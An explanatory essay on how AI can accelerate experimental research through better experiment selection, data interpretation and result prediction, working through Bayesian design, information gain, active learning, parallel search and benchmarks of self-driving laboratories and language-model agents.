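# Choosing experiments, interpreting data and predicting results: three separate ways AI can speed up research

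## Three ways to learn faster without running more experiments

Experimental research runs in a cycle. A researcher starts with a question, chooses an experiment that bears on it, runs the experiment, draws a conclusion from the result, and revises their picture of the world, which suggests the next question. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* (Loredo) reduces this cycle to repeated observation, inference and design. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that ran the cycle to study yeast genes. Adam's software stored rival hypotheses as logical statements and chose experiments that would distinguish between them. Its robotics carried out the experiments, and the software then interpreted the data and updated the probability of each hypothesis.

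Research speeds up if a turn of this cycle takes less time, or if the researcher needs fewer turns. The obvious place to start is the running of experiments. Throughput is the number of experiments run per unit of time or money, and laboratories raise it with robots, faster instruments and more staff. Three other routes leave throughput where it is:

- Experiment selection is deciding which experiments to run, so that each tells more or comes closer to the goal.
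- Interpretation is drawing conclusions from results that already exist.
- Prediction is using a model to estimate the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

A system can be very good at one of these tasks without doing the others. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, but it does not choose which question to ask or design the experiment to answer it. As King points out, people generally define the problem for such a model and pick its training data.

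### Finding the best of 1,000 catalysts

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 recipes for a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction, and its chemists want the recipe with the highest yield. Their measurements vary from run to run, so they run every recipe three times and take the average. At 30 runs a day, the 3,000 runs take 100 days. Here are four ways to finish sooner, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

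| What the laboratory changes | Runs needed | Runs a day | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,000 | 30 | 100 |
| Throughput: a robot does five times as many runs | 3,000 | 150 | 20 |
| Selection: the search reaches the best recipe after trying 200 | 600 | 30 | 20 |
| Interpretation: one run per recipe is precise enough | 1,000 | 30 | 33 |
| Prediction: a model trained on 200 recipes covers the other 800 | 660 | 30 | 22 |

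The robot delivers the same 3,000 runs sooner, and the laboratory still pays for the materials in all of them.

With better selection, the chemists notice from early results that the good recipes have similar nickel content, and they try similar amounts in the next runs. This is condition choice, which means picking the next compound, recipe or setting within a fixed set-up. Selection also includes assay choice, which means picking the test. The chemists measure yield in a glass tube over an hour, but they could have used a pilot reactor over a month. The third kind of selection is question choice. Somebody decided to look for a better catalyst, when a cheaper raw material might have saved more.

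For the interpretation row, we assume that most of the scatter comes from a drifting temperature sensor, and that the drift shows up in calibration logs the laboratory already keeps. A chemist who corrects for the drift gets as much precision from one run as from the average of three uncorrected runs. Unlike selection, interpretation can also help years after a campaign has finished.

For prediction, the chemists run 200 recipes three times each and train a model on the results. The model estimates the yields of the other 800, and the chemists run only the 20 most promising to check the estimates. They rely on estimates alone for the remaining 780, so if one of those is badly wrong, they will have no experimental result to correct it.

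The selection row also involves some prediction. Chemists who stop after 200 recipes must believe that none of the other 800 is better, which is a prediction about recipes they never tested. The routes often overlap like this, so it helps to define each one exactly.

### The same definitions in symbols

Let θ stand for whatever the researcher wants to know, d for the design of an experiment and y for its result. The researcher's beliefs beforehand are a probability distribution p(θ), called the prior. A model of the experiment supplies p(y | θ, d), the probability of each result if θ were the truth and the researcher ran d. Then:

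- Prediction estimates the result of d without running it: p(y | d) = Σ p(y | θ, d) p(θ), summed over the possible values of θ.
- Interpretation computes what to believe once the result is in: p(θ | y, d) = p(y | θ, d) p(θ) / p(y | d).
- Selection picks the d with the highest expected usefulness: Σ p(y | d) U(d, y), summed over the possible results, where U(d, y) is the value of getting result y from experiment d, less its cost.

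This is the standard framework of Bayesian experimental design, though *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) uses ξ instead of d. It usually measures an experiment's usefulness by information, meaning how much the result narrows the beliefs about θ. Loredo traces that idea to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956. Throughput, the number of (d, y) pairs that the laboratory collects in a day, appears in none of the three formulas.

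A small calculation uses all three. Suppose yields drop whenever the reactor runs hot, and the chemists consider two causes equally likely: heat makes the metal particles clump, or an impurity poisons them. Test A repeats a hot recipe on a material that resists clumping. The yield would recover with probability 0.9 if clumping is the cause and 0.2 if poisoning is. Before the test, the predicted chance of recovery is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If the chemists run it and the yield recovers, interpreting that result raises the probability of clumping from 0.5 to 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82.

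Test B would use more catalyst, and the yield would recover with probability 0.6 whether the cause is clumping or poisoning. It is slightly more likely than test A to produce a good yield, but its result could not shift the odds between the two causes. Test A is better for chemists who want to know the cause, and test B is better if they only want yield today. Their beliefs and predictions are the same in both cases, and only U differs. Loredo therefore treats choosing an experiment as a decision problem, separate from inference, because probabilities alone do not determine what to do next.

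Both of the other formulas contain the predicted result p(y | d), so any careful selection involves prediction. The estimate counts as part of selection if the laboratory then runs d, and as a replacement for the experiment if the laboratory accepts the estimate without running d. Rainforth and colleagues note that a researcher who could predict the outcome exactly would not need to run the experiment.

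### Two meanings of "sample efficiency"

Another breakdown uses three factors: throughput, modelling efficiency and exploration quality. Modelling efficiency is how much general insight a researcher gets from a given observation, which is close to interpretation. Exploration quality is how informative the chosen experiments are, which is close to selection. It depends on deliberate planning and research taste. Research taste is a feel for which experiments will be informative, and it comes largely from experience in the particular field.

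People often use "sample efficiency" to mean both modelling efficiency and exploration quality. In most of machine learning, a sample-efficient method is one that forms an accurate model from few observations. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting, the phrase can also mean choosing actions that yield more informative observations. Suppose two laboratories each find a good catalyst in 200 runs, where a rival needs 1,000. One chose its recipes well, while the other chose at random and analysed the results well. Both are five times as sample-efficient as the rival. If each then had to work from an archive of old results, with no new runs allowed, only the laboratory with the good analysis would keep its advantage, because the other's came from choosing which runs to do.

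The two divisions treat simulation differently. Under exploration quality, every simulation is an aid to choosing experiments, from a rough mental model to a perfect simulation that seems to make experiments unnecessary. The definitions above count a simulation as prediction whenever its output replaces a run. Prediction is a separate category because a bad prediction that nobody checks stays in the record as if it were a finding, whereas a badly chosen experiment wastes one run and its result usually shows this.

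### Three cases that are hard to classify

A simulation can be either a prediction or an experiment, depending on what the project counts as its results. We therefore have to identify the experiment before we can say which of the three ways saved it. Density functional theory (DFT) is a method for computing the energy of a material from quantum mechanics. For a chemist with a reactor, a DFT calculation of how strongly a gas sticks to a metal surface is a prediction, since a laboratory could measure something that depends on it. Kavalsky, Hegde and colleagues (2022), in *By how much can closed-loop frameworks accelerate computational materials discovery?*, studied a catalyst search in which the DFT calculation was the experiment. Each calculation took about 20 hours even with good settings, so researchers had to ration them as a laboratory rations runs. The predictions came from a machine-learning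 model that estimated the DFT results.

Kavalsky and colleagues timed each part of the work, so their total speed-up can be split by route. Automation and better starting guesses cut a calculation from 72 hours, including the time a stopped job waits for somebody to notice it, to 20 hours, a 3.6-fold gain in throughput. An algorithm that chose which materials to compute found all of the roughly 30 good ones in a set of about 300 three times faster than random search, a gain in selection. Multiplying the two gains gives about 11, close to the tenfold speed-up the team reports. Replacing some calculations with model estimates raised the speed-up to between 15 and 20 times. The team cautions that the selection gain probably overstates the improvement over human practice, because chemists do not search at random.

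Pilot studies are harder to classify, because a small experiment before a large one can serve several routes. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026), a workshop proposal with no results yet, describes how developers of antibody drugs grow cells in miniature bioreactors, adjusting feed, acidity, temperature and oxygen, before they scale up. Deciding to test in a miniature reactor is assay choice, and because small runs are cheap, it also raises throughput. When developers use the small runs to choose conditions for the production tank, the runs serve selection. When the company trusts the small runs enough to skip some of the large ones, it is using them for prediction.

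Hur and Lee want an AI agent to make that last decision case by case. In their example from metal 3D printing, a quick hardness test is used to estimate tensile strength, which is slow to measure. The agent would accept the estimate when its uncertainty is low and order the slow measurement when it is high. The estimate works within one family of alloys. It is unreliable when hidden pores determine where the metal breaks, because the hardness test presses a point into the surface and does not detect them.

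An active learning algorithm both predicts and selects, using the results so far to pick the next experiments. The version in Kavalsky and colleagues starts by training a model on 10 materials whose properties have already been computed. The model predicts the property of interest for every other candidate, with an uncertainty. The algorithm then picks a candidate, computes its property with DFT, adds the result to the training data and repeats. Each round includes predictions for hundreds of materials, but as long as these are used only to rank what to compute next, the saving comes from selection.

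The same team also used the loop to build a replacement for DFT. In the search for good catalysts, the algorithm had picked whichever candidate was most likely to fall in the target range. This time it picked the one the model was least certain about, which reduced the number of calculations needed to train the model. After about a quarter of the dataset, the model was accurate enough for its predictions to replace the remaining calculations.

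### Which route did the work?

A system that speeds up research in several ways may owe its success to only one of them. Self-driving laboratories, which run experiments without human intervention, are a common example. According to *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025), they combine automation that increases the rate of experiments with algorithms that select them. If such a laboratory finds a material ten times faster, the overall speedup does not show how much each part contributed. Researchers can find out by disabling one part and checking whether performance drops.

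Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, did this with an agent built on a large language model. The agent chose genes to switch off, 128 at a time for five rounds, looking for hits, meaning genes whose loss produces a given effect in cells. It saw the results of each round before choosing again. The researchers also ran it with shuffled results, so that each gene was paired with another gene's outcome. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the underlying model, the agent found an average of 59.4 hits in one dataset with true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. In another dataset the figures were 78.8 and 79.4. The agent's picks were good because of the model's prior knowledge of genes, p(θ) in the notation above, and the test detected no further benefit from interpreting the new results.

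That finding no longer holds for stronger models. *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on a range of newer language models, hiding the results instead of shuffling them, and every model did worse without them. The language models still gained much less from seeing results than AssayFormer, a small network the team trained on 1,349 past gene screens to make use of feedback. The team's combined system therefore uses a language model to pick genes for the first three rounds, when there is little besides prior knowledge to go on, and AssayFormer for the remaining seven.

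*Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) found nearly the reverse. The models interpreted data capably but were held back by choosing experiments poorly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol each had twelve rounds to work out an unknown equation, measuring two new conditions per round. The curve declined smoothly along one input except for a narrow peak that covered 7% of the range, and the starting data missed the peak. Random sampling would enter the peak region in 82% of trials, but Sonnet 5.5 entered it in 19 of 32 trials (59%) and GPT-6.1-Sol in only one. Both models had fitted smooth curves to the early data. GPT-6.1-Sol in particular kept measuring where its curves disagreed most, which was almost never inside the peak.

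Yet in a larger set of 64 trials, Sonnet 5.5 recovered the right equation all ten times that it measured three or more positions across the peak. In the 32 shared trials, Sonnet 5.5 solved seven and GPT-6.1-Sol solved none, and someone who saw only those scores might have concluded that the models were bad at fitting equations. The task was artificial and the models could not run code, so the exact rates may not carry over to laboratories.

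In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) examined the parts of a single loop more systematically. They replayed 36 existing datasets on how mutations change a protein's fitness, starting with 96 measurements and adding 96 in each of six rounds. A language model could edit the program that predicted fitness, choose which mutants to measure next, and revise both as results came in. In their main comparison, they detected no advantage in ranking the mutants from giving the model this full control rather than making random edits.

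When Zeng and Luo chose mutants at random instead of letting the language model choose them, the model's edits improved the ranking from 0.603 to 0.647 on a transformed correlation score. Giving the model control over measurements alone produced no detectable gain over fixed rules, and repeated feedback produced no detectable gain over a single recommendation. Full control recovered more of the very best mutants than random edits did, with a score of 0.391 against 0.359, but a standard selection rule with no language model reached 0.383. The language model's clearest contribution was therefore to prediction, but this result comes from exploratory comparisons and deserves less weight than the main result, which Zeng and Luo had specified in advance.

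### Why forecasts of AI progress depend on the route

Researchers test a new AI training method by training models with it, which can take a great deal of computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts the need for such compute-heavy experiments among the strongest objections to a scenario in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace without additional hardware. The evidence on how far research labour can make up for scarce compute is mixed. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two economic models to data from four leading AI laboratories. Labour and compute are substitutes in the first model but complements in the second, which accounts for the scale of state-of-the-art AI models, so that adding more of one helps little without more of the other.

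If experiments do limit the pace of research, AI that only writes code faster will still have to wait for experiments to run on the same computers. AI that is better at selecting experiments, interpreting data or predicting results could still speed up research, and some forecasts rely on this. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It treats research effort as experiment throughput multiplied by research taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) attributes that model's fast timelines, with superintelligence by about mid-2031, to full coding automation and superhuman research taste. Taste in the broad sense is skill at picking problems, designing experiments and judging what their results show, so a single number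 for taste covers both selection and interpretation. The forecast therefore depends on how much AI improves at each, and the experiments by Cang and by Gupta and colleagues suggest that the two need not improve together.

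## How much better choice of experiments can save in principle

The problem limits how many experiments even a perfect chooser can save. For some problems, ten well-chosen tests can replace a thousand, while for others the best possible choice is no better than picking at random. The difference depends on how much a single test can reveal, which researchers can estimate before running it.

### Expected information gain

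Lindley proposed the standard measure in 1956, for experiments that people run to gain knowledge and not to reach a decision. It builds on entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, which is H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ) and comes in bits. Two equally likely causes amount to 1 bit of uncertainty, 1,000 equally likely causes to about 10 bits, and certainty to 0. The expected information gain (EIG) of an experiment d is the average fall in entropy from running it:

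EIG(d) = H(θ) − Σ p(y | d) H(θ | y, d)

H(θ | y, d) is the uncertainty that remains after result y, and the sum averages it over the possible results.

The chemists who suspect clumping and poisoning equally as the cause of their low yields start with 1 bit of uncertainty. The probability that the yield recovers in test A is 0.55. If it does, the probability of clumping rises to 0.82 and 0.68 bits remain. If it does not, the probability of clumping falls to 0.11 and 0.50 bits remain. On average 0.60 bits remain, so the EIG of test A is 0.40 bits. Test B has the same chance of recovery under both causes, so its EIG is zero. Running test A a second time would add only about 0.21 bits, because the second result would partly repeat the information from the first.

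There is an equivalent formula, which is often easier to think with. *Optimal experimental design* shows that EIG equals the mutual information between θ and the result, and mutual information is symmetric:

EIG(d) = H(y | d) − Σ p(θ) H(y | θ, d)

It is how uncertain the result is now, minus how uncertain it would still be if we knew the cause. For test A this is 0.993 − 0.595, or 0.40 bits again. For test B it is 0.971 − 0.971, or zero, because knowing the cause would not make B's result any easier to predict. A chemist who ran the experiment with the least predictable result, a strategy that *Optimal experimental design* (2024) calls maximum entropy sampling, would rate A and B almost equally, because their results are about equally uncertain now.

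### Seeking a better model or a better catalyst

Selection algorithms can serve either of the goals that separated tests A and B, understanding or yield. Active learning in the strict sense picks experiments that improve a model over the whole range. Bayesian optimisation picks experiments that help to find the best point, and it can leave the model poor everywhere else. Di Fiore, Nardelli and Mainini (2023), in *Active Learning and Bayesian Optimization*, describe the two as versions of one loop with different goals, and complain that researchers often use the names as synonyms. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) also separates Bayesian optimisation from experimental design that aims to learn a model's parameters, but notes that people in machine learning use "active learning" as the broader term.

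*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the standard cycle for finding the best point. The chemists begin by measuring a few recipes, often picked at random. They then fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every untested recipe a predicted yield μ and a standard deviation σ. The model assumes that similar recipes have similar yields, so σ is small near measured recipes and grows with distance from them.

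Next comes the acquisition function, a rule that scores how useful each possible test would be. A common one is expected improvement, the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best yield so far, counting anything worse as zero. If the best yield so far is f*, and z = (μ − f*)/σ, then

EI = (μ − f*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z)

where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best yield so far is 70%, and three untested recipes remain of interest (the numbers are invented):

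| Nickel content | Predicted yield (μ) | Standard deviation (σ) | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 71 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 20% | 65 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 35% | 40 | 12 | 0.02 |

A chemist who trusted the predictions alone would test the recipe with 12% nickel. An active learner in the strict sense might test the one with 35%, where the model is least certain. Expected improvement is highest for the 20% recipe, which will probably fall short of the record but could beat it by a wide margin. Suppose the chemists test it and it yields 62%. When they refit the model, its predictions for recipes with similar nickel content become lower and more certain. The 12% recipe now has the highest expected improvement, so they test it next. When the budget runs out, they take either the best recipe they measured or the one with the highest predicted yield.

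Frazier recommends the method for problems with fewer than about 20 adjustable inputs, where each test is expensive and at most a few hundred can be run. The result also has to vary continuously with the inputs. If a small change in a recipe could change the yield by any amount, measuring one recipe would reveal nothing about similar ones, and the model would have no basis for ranking them.

### Thresholds and needles

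Suppose a drug kills a bacterium at every dose above some threshold. A laboratory has prepared 1,000 doses in increasing order, knows that the highest one works, and wants to find the lowest one that does. If it tests dose 500 first, either result rules out half the possibilities. Each later test halves what remains, so this method, called binary search, needs at most ten tests, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A yes-or-no test provides at most 1 bit of information, and identifying one dose among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so no method can reliably do it in fewer than ten tests.

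Now suppose that exactly one of 1,000 unrelated compounds kills the bacterium, and the chemists have no reason to favour any of them. Testing a compound that fails rules out only that compound. The first test has an EIG of about 0.011 bits, compared with 1 bit for the first threshold test. The chemists will need about 500 tests on average, whatever order they choose.

Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005) gave a general account of this difference for tests with yes-or-no results and no errors. A test is useful if, whichever way it comes out, it eliminates a large share of the pairs of explanations that differ enough to matter. Dasgupta calls this guaranteed share ρ, and showed that the number of tests needed with careful choice grows roughly as 1/ρ. For the threshold, ρ is about one half at every stage, so a few more tests greatly increase precision. Choosing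 tests cleverly is no better than choosing them at random for needles, because ρ is about 1 divided by the number of candidates.

Some problems involve both kinds of search. Consider a drug that works only between a minimum and a maximum dose. If the chemists know that this window covers at least 100 neighbouring doses out of 1,000, they can test every hundredth dose to be sure of hitting it. Those ten tests, plus at most seven for each edge by binary search, make at most 24. If the window might be a single dose wide, they might have to test almost every dose. Dasgupta likewise found that the search for the first positive case is the stage that can take many tests, and that the number depends on how large the window is.

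The narrow peak in Cang's experiment was a window of this kind. It covered 7% of the range, so at least one of 15 evenly spaced measurements would have fallen inside it, and the models were allowed 24.

Prior knowledge can shorten the search for one active compound among many. Suppose a chemist can name 100 compounds that contain the active one with probability 0.9. Testing those first cuts the average from 500 tests to about 100. The gain comes from what the chemist knew at the start, since each failed test still eliminates only one compound. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that the gene-picking agent they tested chose well even when they shuffled its results.

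### What errors do to the saving

*Active Learning* (2020) notes that binary search works badly with even a small amount of measurement noise. If each test has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer, all ten tests are right only 35% of the time, and one early mistake sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. If the errors in repeated runs are independent, running each test five times and taking the majority result raises the chance of success to about 92%. This takes 50 tests, still far fewer than 999.

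Repetition does not help if the model is wrong. Some bacteria might survive a high dose for reasons that no threshold can capture, so even the best threshold misclassifies a share ν of cases. Dasgupta shows in *Two faces of active learning* how this limits the saving. If an error rate much larger than ν is acceptable, choosing experiments can still give an exponential saving. Getting closer to the best threshold still takes fewer experiments than random testing, but only by a factor of about 1/ν. If the best threshold is wrong in 10% of cases, the saving is roughly tenfold, ignoring constants. Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (2025) that an advantage of this kind exists for every class of rules. Earlier general results had guaranteed it only for some classes.

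Choosing experiments adaptively can also give worse results than choosing them at random. In an example from *Two faces of active learning*, the cases lie along a line in four clusters, and the two outer clusters hold 90% of them. A small random sample will probably contain only cases from the outer clusters. The learner places its boundary between them, in one of the small clusters, and from then on tests only cases near that boundary, so it never tests the other small cluster. It ends with 5% errors however many tests it runs, although 2.5% was possible. Random sampling would eventually have exposed the mistake.

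One remedy is to keep every rule that fits the results so far and test any case on which those rules disagree. The neglected cluster then gets tested too. Dasgupta calls such learners "mellow" because they do not look for the most informative test, and shows that they still reduce the number of tests exponentially in a wide range of problems. For finding a threshold, at least, avoiding redundant tests achieves most of the savings that an ideal choice of tests would.

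### One test at a time, or many at once

In binary search, each dose depends on the previous result, so the tests can't be run in parallel, which is the usual way to raise throughput. If the chemists ran all their tests in one round, they would need 999, because skipping any dose below the highest could leave two possible thresholds that they couldn't tell apart. With two rounds, they would need at most 62 tests. They would first test 31 evenly spaced doses, which would narrow the answer to at most 32 possible thresholds, and then test up to 31 doses within that range.

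The table shows how long each search takes if a test lasts one day. The threshold figures are for the worst case and the needle figures are averages.

| Tests run at once | Threshold: tests | Threshold: days | Needle: days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | about 500 |
| 3 | 15 | 5 | 167 |
| 9 | 27 | 3 | 56 |
| 31 | 62 | 2 | 17 |
| 999 | 999 | 1 | 1 |

Running 31 tests at once makes the needle search 30 times faster but the threshold search only five times faster. *On Parallel Searching* (Snir, 1985) proved more generally that when computers search a sorted list, the best possible speedup from p processors is only a factor of log₂(p + 1). Parallel equipment therefore helps most in searches where choosing experiments well saves little.

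In *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds*, Brânzei, Paparas and Recker (2020) worked out how many tests a search needs when they are run in k rounds. For an ordered search among n items, the number grows as k × n^(1/k). An unordered search needs about n(k + 1)/(2k) tests on average, which for 1,000 compounds is 1,000 in one round, 750 in two and close to 500 in many. This saving comes from stopping once the right compound is found, and the choice of which compound to test doesn't contribute to it.

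In the threshold search, going from one round to two removes 937 tests, while going from two rounds to ten removes only another 52. A laboratory that works in large batches can therefore keep much of the benefit of adaptive choice if it uses the results to choose its remaining tests at least once. Frazier describes versions of Bayesian optimisation that choose a whole batch of tests at a time.

Two laboratories with the same throughput can also differ in speed. Suppose one robot runs five tests at once, each lasting a day, and another runs one at a time but finishes five a day. They find the needle equally fast, but the first robot needs four days to find the threshold and the second needs two, because it can use each result to choose the next test. The time people take to decide matters for the same reason. If a committee meets weekly to pick the next dose, ten rounds take ten weeks, but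 they would take ten days if software picked each dose immediately.

The better arrangement depends on what each test costs. If the doses fit on a few plates and a robot can fill them for almost nothing, the laboratory should test all 999 at once and get the answer the next day. If each test is a study in animals, running ten in sequence is far cheaper and kills far fewer animals.

### Choosing conditions, assays and questions

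The needle search is slow only if the chemists test compounds one by one. If they can mix compounds in one sample, they can number them from 0 to 999 in binary, using ten digits for each, and prepare ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. Writing 1 for each active mixture and 0 for each inactive one then gives the number of the active compound. This takes ten tests, which can all run on the same day.

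Brânzei and colleagues trace this idea, group testing, to Robert Dorfman's work in 1943, and give the example of finding infected people by combining blood samples. Mixtures can also be tested one after another. *Statistical two-round search for one excellent element* (2026) notes that once a test shows that a group of n items contains the target, repeatedly splitting the group isolates it in about log₂ n further tests. For compounds, this works only if the active one still shows an effect when diluted among about 500 others, and if none of the others masks or mimics that effect.

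Choosing the order of the compounds (condition choice) could not reduce the number of tests below 500, but mixing them (assay choice) reduced it to ten. Yet most formal methods address only condition choice. Bayesian optimisation, as Frazier describes it, starts with the function to maximise and the set of allowed inputs already specified. The self-driving laboratories that King surveys likewise select and run experiments within a defined domain.

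The mathematics does not require this restriction, because d in the formula for EIG can stand for any experiment. Comparing test A with test B was already a choice between tests. The hard part is supplying p(y | θ, d), the model of the experiment. Within one set-up, every new measurement helps to improve that model. To compare a one-hour test in a glass tube with a month in a pilot reactor, the chemists must know how results in one relate to results in the other, and they can learn this only from recipes tested in both. Frazier covers extensions in which an algorithm chooses among several sources of information that differ in cost and accuracy. People still have to list the sources and choose the quantity of interest.

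Choosing a research question is harder to formalise, because EIG counts every bit equally. One bit about why a catalyst fails scores the same as one bit about the colour of its packaging. Rainforth and colleagues address a mild form of this problem by separating the parameters a researcher wants to learn from "nuisance" parameters, which the model needs but the researcher doesn't care about. Somebody has to make this distinction before the calculation starts. To compare two research questions, they would also have to specify how valuable each answer would be. King lists identifying important questions, not merely tractable ones, among the strengths human scientists still have over AI.

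Even a perfect search can pick the wrong catalyst if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose an algorithm finds the recipe with the highest one-hour yield among the 1,000 catalysts on its first attempt. That recipe, number 417, yields 92% in the glass tube, but its metal particles clump within days, and after a month in the pilot reactor it yields 31%. Recipe 88 yields 85% in the tube and 78% after a month. The company needs a catalyst that lasts, so a worse algorithm that happened to stop at recipe 88 would have served it better.

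Changing the assay would fix the problem but make the tests much slower. A faster test with higher predictive validity, meaning that its scores correlate better with the outcome that ultimately matters, might also fix it. The chemists might also have caught the error when interpreting their data, if the yield of recipe 417 was already falling towards the end of its hour in the tube.

If the chemists wanted a durable catalyst and used the one-hour yield as a stand-in, they chose the wrong assay. If they set out to find the catalyst with the highest yield in the first hour, the assay was right but they answered the wrong question. The runs, data and winning recipe would be the same in both cases, so nobody could tell the two mistakes apart without a record of the original aim.

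## What active-learning campaigns have achieved

Most measurements of experiment selection concern the choice of experimental conditions, which is the easiest kind of selection to test. Researchers fix the set-up, let an algorithm and another method search for the same thing, and count how many experiments each one needs. The measured reduction in experiments depends as much on the other method as on the algorithm. For example, an algorithm can need a sixth as many experiments as random choice but only slightly fewer than a good chemist.

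### The Robot Scientist

In *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004), King and colleagues tested an early version of Adam on a problem that biologists had already solved. The robot had to work out what certain yeast genes do in the pathway that makes aromatic amino acids.

The team used eight strains of yeast, each missing one gene it needed to grow on a basic medium. The robot added one or two chemicals from the pathway and tested whether the strain grew. *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009) gives the example of a strain that grows with prephenate but not with chorismate. Its missing gene probably encodes the enzyme that turns chorismate into prephenate.

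Nine chemicals, used alone or in pairs, make 45 possible media for each gene and 360 experiments in total. According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, running them all would take more than 180 days. The robot had five rounds of experiments, or about ten days.

In each round, its software looked for the test that would lead to a single surviving hypothesis at the lowest expected cost. Finding the best sequence of tests exactly takes too much computation, so King, Young and colleagues (2005), in *The Robot Scientist Project*, give an approximation:

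expected cost ≈ C + m × [p × J(growth) + (1 − p) × J(no growth)]

C is the price of the test, p is the probability that the yeast grows, and m is the average price of the other tests. J is roughly the entropy, in bits, of the hypotheses that would remain after each result, so it estimates how many more yes-or-no tests the robot will need. The rule is close to maximising expected information gain, but it also takes prices into account.

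The team compared the software with two simpler rules, picking an experiment at random and picking the cheapest one left. The same robot ran the experiments for all three methods, so the differences came from selection and not from automation. The software's choices cost a third as much as those made by the cheapest-first rule and a hundredth as much as random choices.

Random choice did so badly largely because one chemical is very expensive. Phosphoenolpyruvate costs over 900 times as much as the cheapest chemical, and a fifth of the 45 media contain it. If a pair of chemicals costs the sum of their prices, phosphoenolpyruvate accounts for almost 90% of the average cost of a random experiment. Cheapest-first involves no biology and was still about 33 times cheaper than random choice, so the threefold saving over cheapest-first better measures what the reasoning about hypotheses added.

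Nine graduate computer scientists and biologists also tried the task. Craven quotes the team as finding no significant difference between the robot and the best human performance in the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy. With only nine people, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. Scientific American's *Robot Scientist As Effective As Humans At Lab Work* reported that the robot spent less than the students because it ran fewer experiments. These findings could both be true if the robot matched the best student and beat the average one.

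The experiments also had limits that no selection rule could remove. About 25% of the robot's growth readings were wrong, mostly because of contamination. For five of the eight genes, the nine available chemicals could only narrow the answer to between two and four enzymes. Narrowing it further would have required another chemical.

### How many experiments algorithms save

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, a review by Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, collects later comparisons from chemistry and materials science. The team found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, but only 40% reported trying to benchmark performance directly. They reviewed 42 studies in detail, which contained 63 benchmarks.

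The acceleration factor (AF) is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a target, divided by the number the algorithm needs. The enhancement factor (EF) is the best result the algorithm has found after n experiments, divided by the best result the reference method has found after the same number.

The AF and EF can differ greatly for the same search. Gongora and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to look for the toughest version of a structure with four adjustable dimensions. They compared it with a grid of 600 designs, each tested three times. The algorithm matched the grid's best result with 18 times fewer experiments, an AF of 18, but its EF was only 1.2. The AF also depends on the target, and rises to 56 if the target is the best result that the algorithm found within a time budget.

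Across the literature, AFs ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. The review lists 33 of them, and grouping these by reference method shows how much the AF depends on that method. The second row combines grids with Latin hypercubes, which spread samples evenly over the range of every input.

| Reference method | Number of AFs | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19 | 5 | 2 to 100 |
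| Grid or Latin hypercube | 6 | 35 | 2.5 to 61 |
| Another algorithm, or a variant of the same one | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4 to 20 |
| People | 2 | 1.3 | both 1.3 |

The groups are small and cover different problems, so the table can't show that grids are worse than random choice. The median of 6 mainly reflects random and evenly spaced designs, which account for 25 of the 33 factors but which few chemists use.

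Only seven of the factors come from running both searches in a laboratory. Another 19 come from replays of old data, and the remaining seven come from computer models. In one replay, Rohr and colleagues used a table of 2,121 catalyst compositions already measured in a laboratory. An algorithm picked a composition, read its result from the table and picked the next. Replays cost little, researchers can repeat them hundreds of times, and the best result in the data is already known. But the algorithm can only choose compositions that somebody has already made, and each time it picks a given composition it gets the same measurement, including its error.

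Replays don't obviously inflate the results, since the seven laboratory comparisons have a higher median, 18. However, four of the seven used a grid or a Latin hypercube as the reference.

Some of the largest acceleration factors are less impressive than they first appear. The factor of 100 comes from MacLeod and colleagues, who wanted palladium films that conduct well and form at a low temperature. Their algorithm matched the result of 10,000 random samples in 100 steps, but both searches were simulations run on a model fitted to experimental data.

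Bateni and colleagues' acceleration factor (AF) of 37.5 for light-emitting quantum dots appears to be 150 divided by 4. They made 150 samples, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, and trained their algorithm on the results. The algorithm then took four more rounds to beat the best of those samples. If the 150 training samples count towards the algorithm's total, the campaign took at least 154 experiments and there was no acceleration.

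Adesiji and colleagues also report that AFs tend to rise with the number of adjustable inputs, which they call a "blessing of dimensionality". That makes sense, because random samples spread more thinly as inputs are added. But the listed AFs follow this trend only loosely, with a median of about 3 for searches with three inputs, 10 for those with four and 7 for those with more than four.

### Why the advantage peaks and then fades

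Adesiji and colleagues also tracked how EF changed during campaigns that used random choice as the reference. It rose at first, peaked at around 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable input, and then declined. If this pattern held, a laboratory with five adjustable inputs would see its largest advantage after around 50 to 100 experiments.

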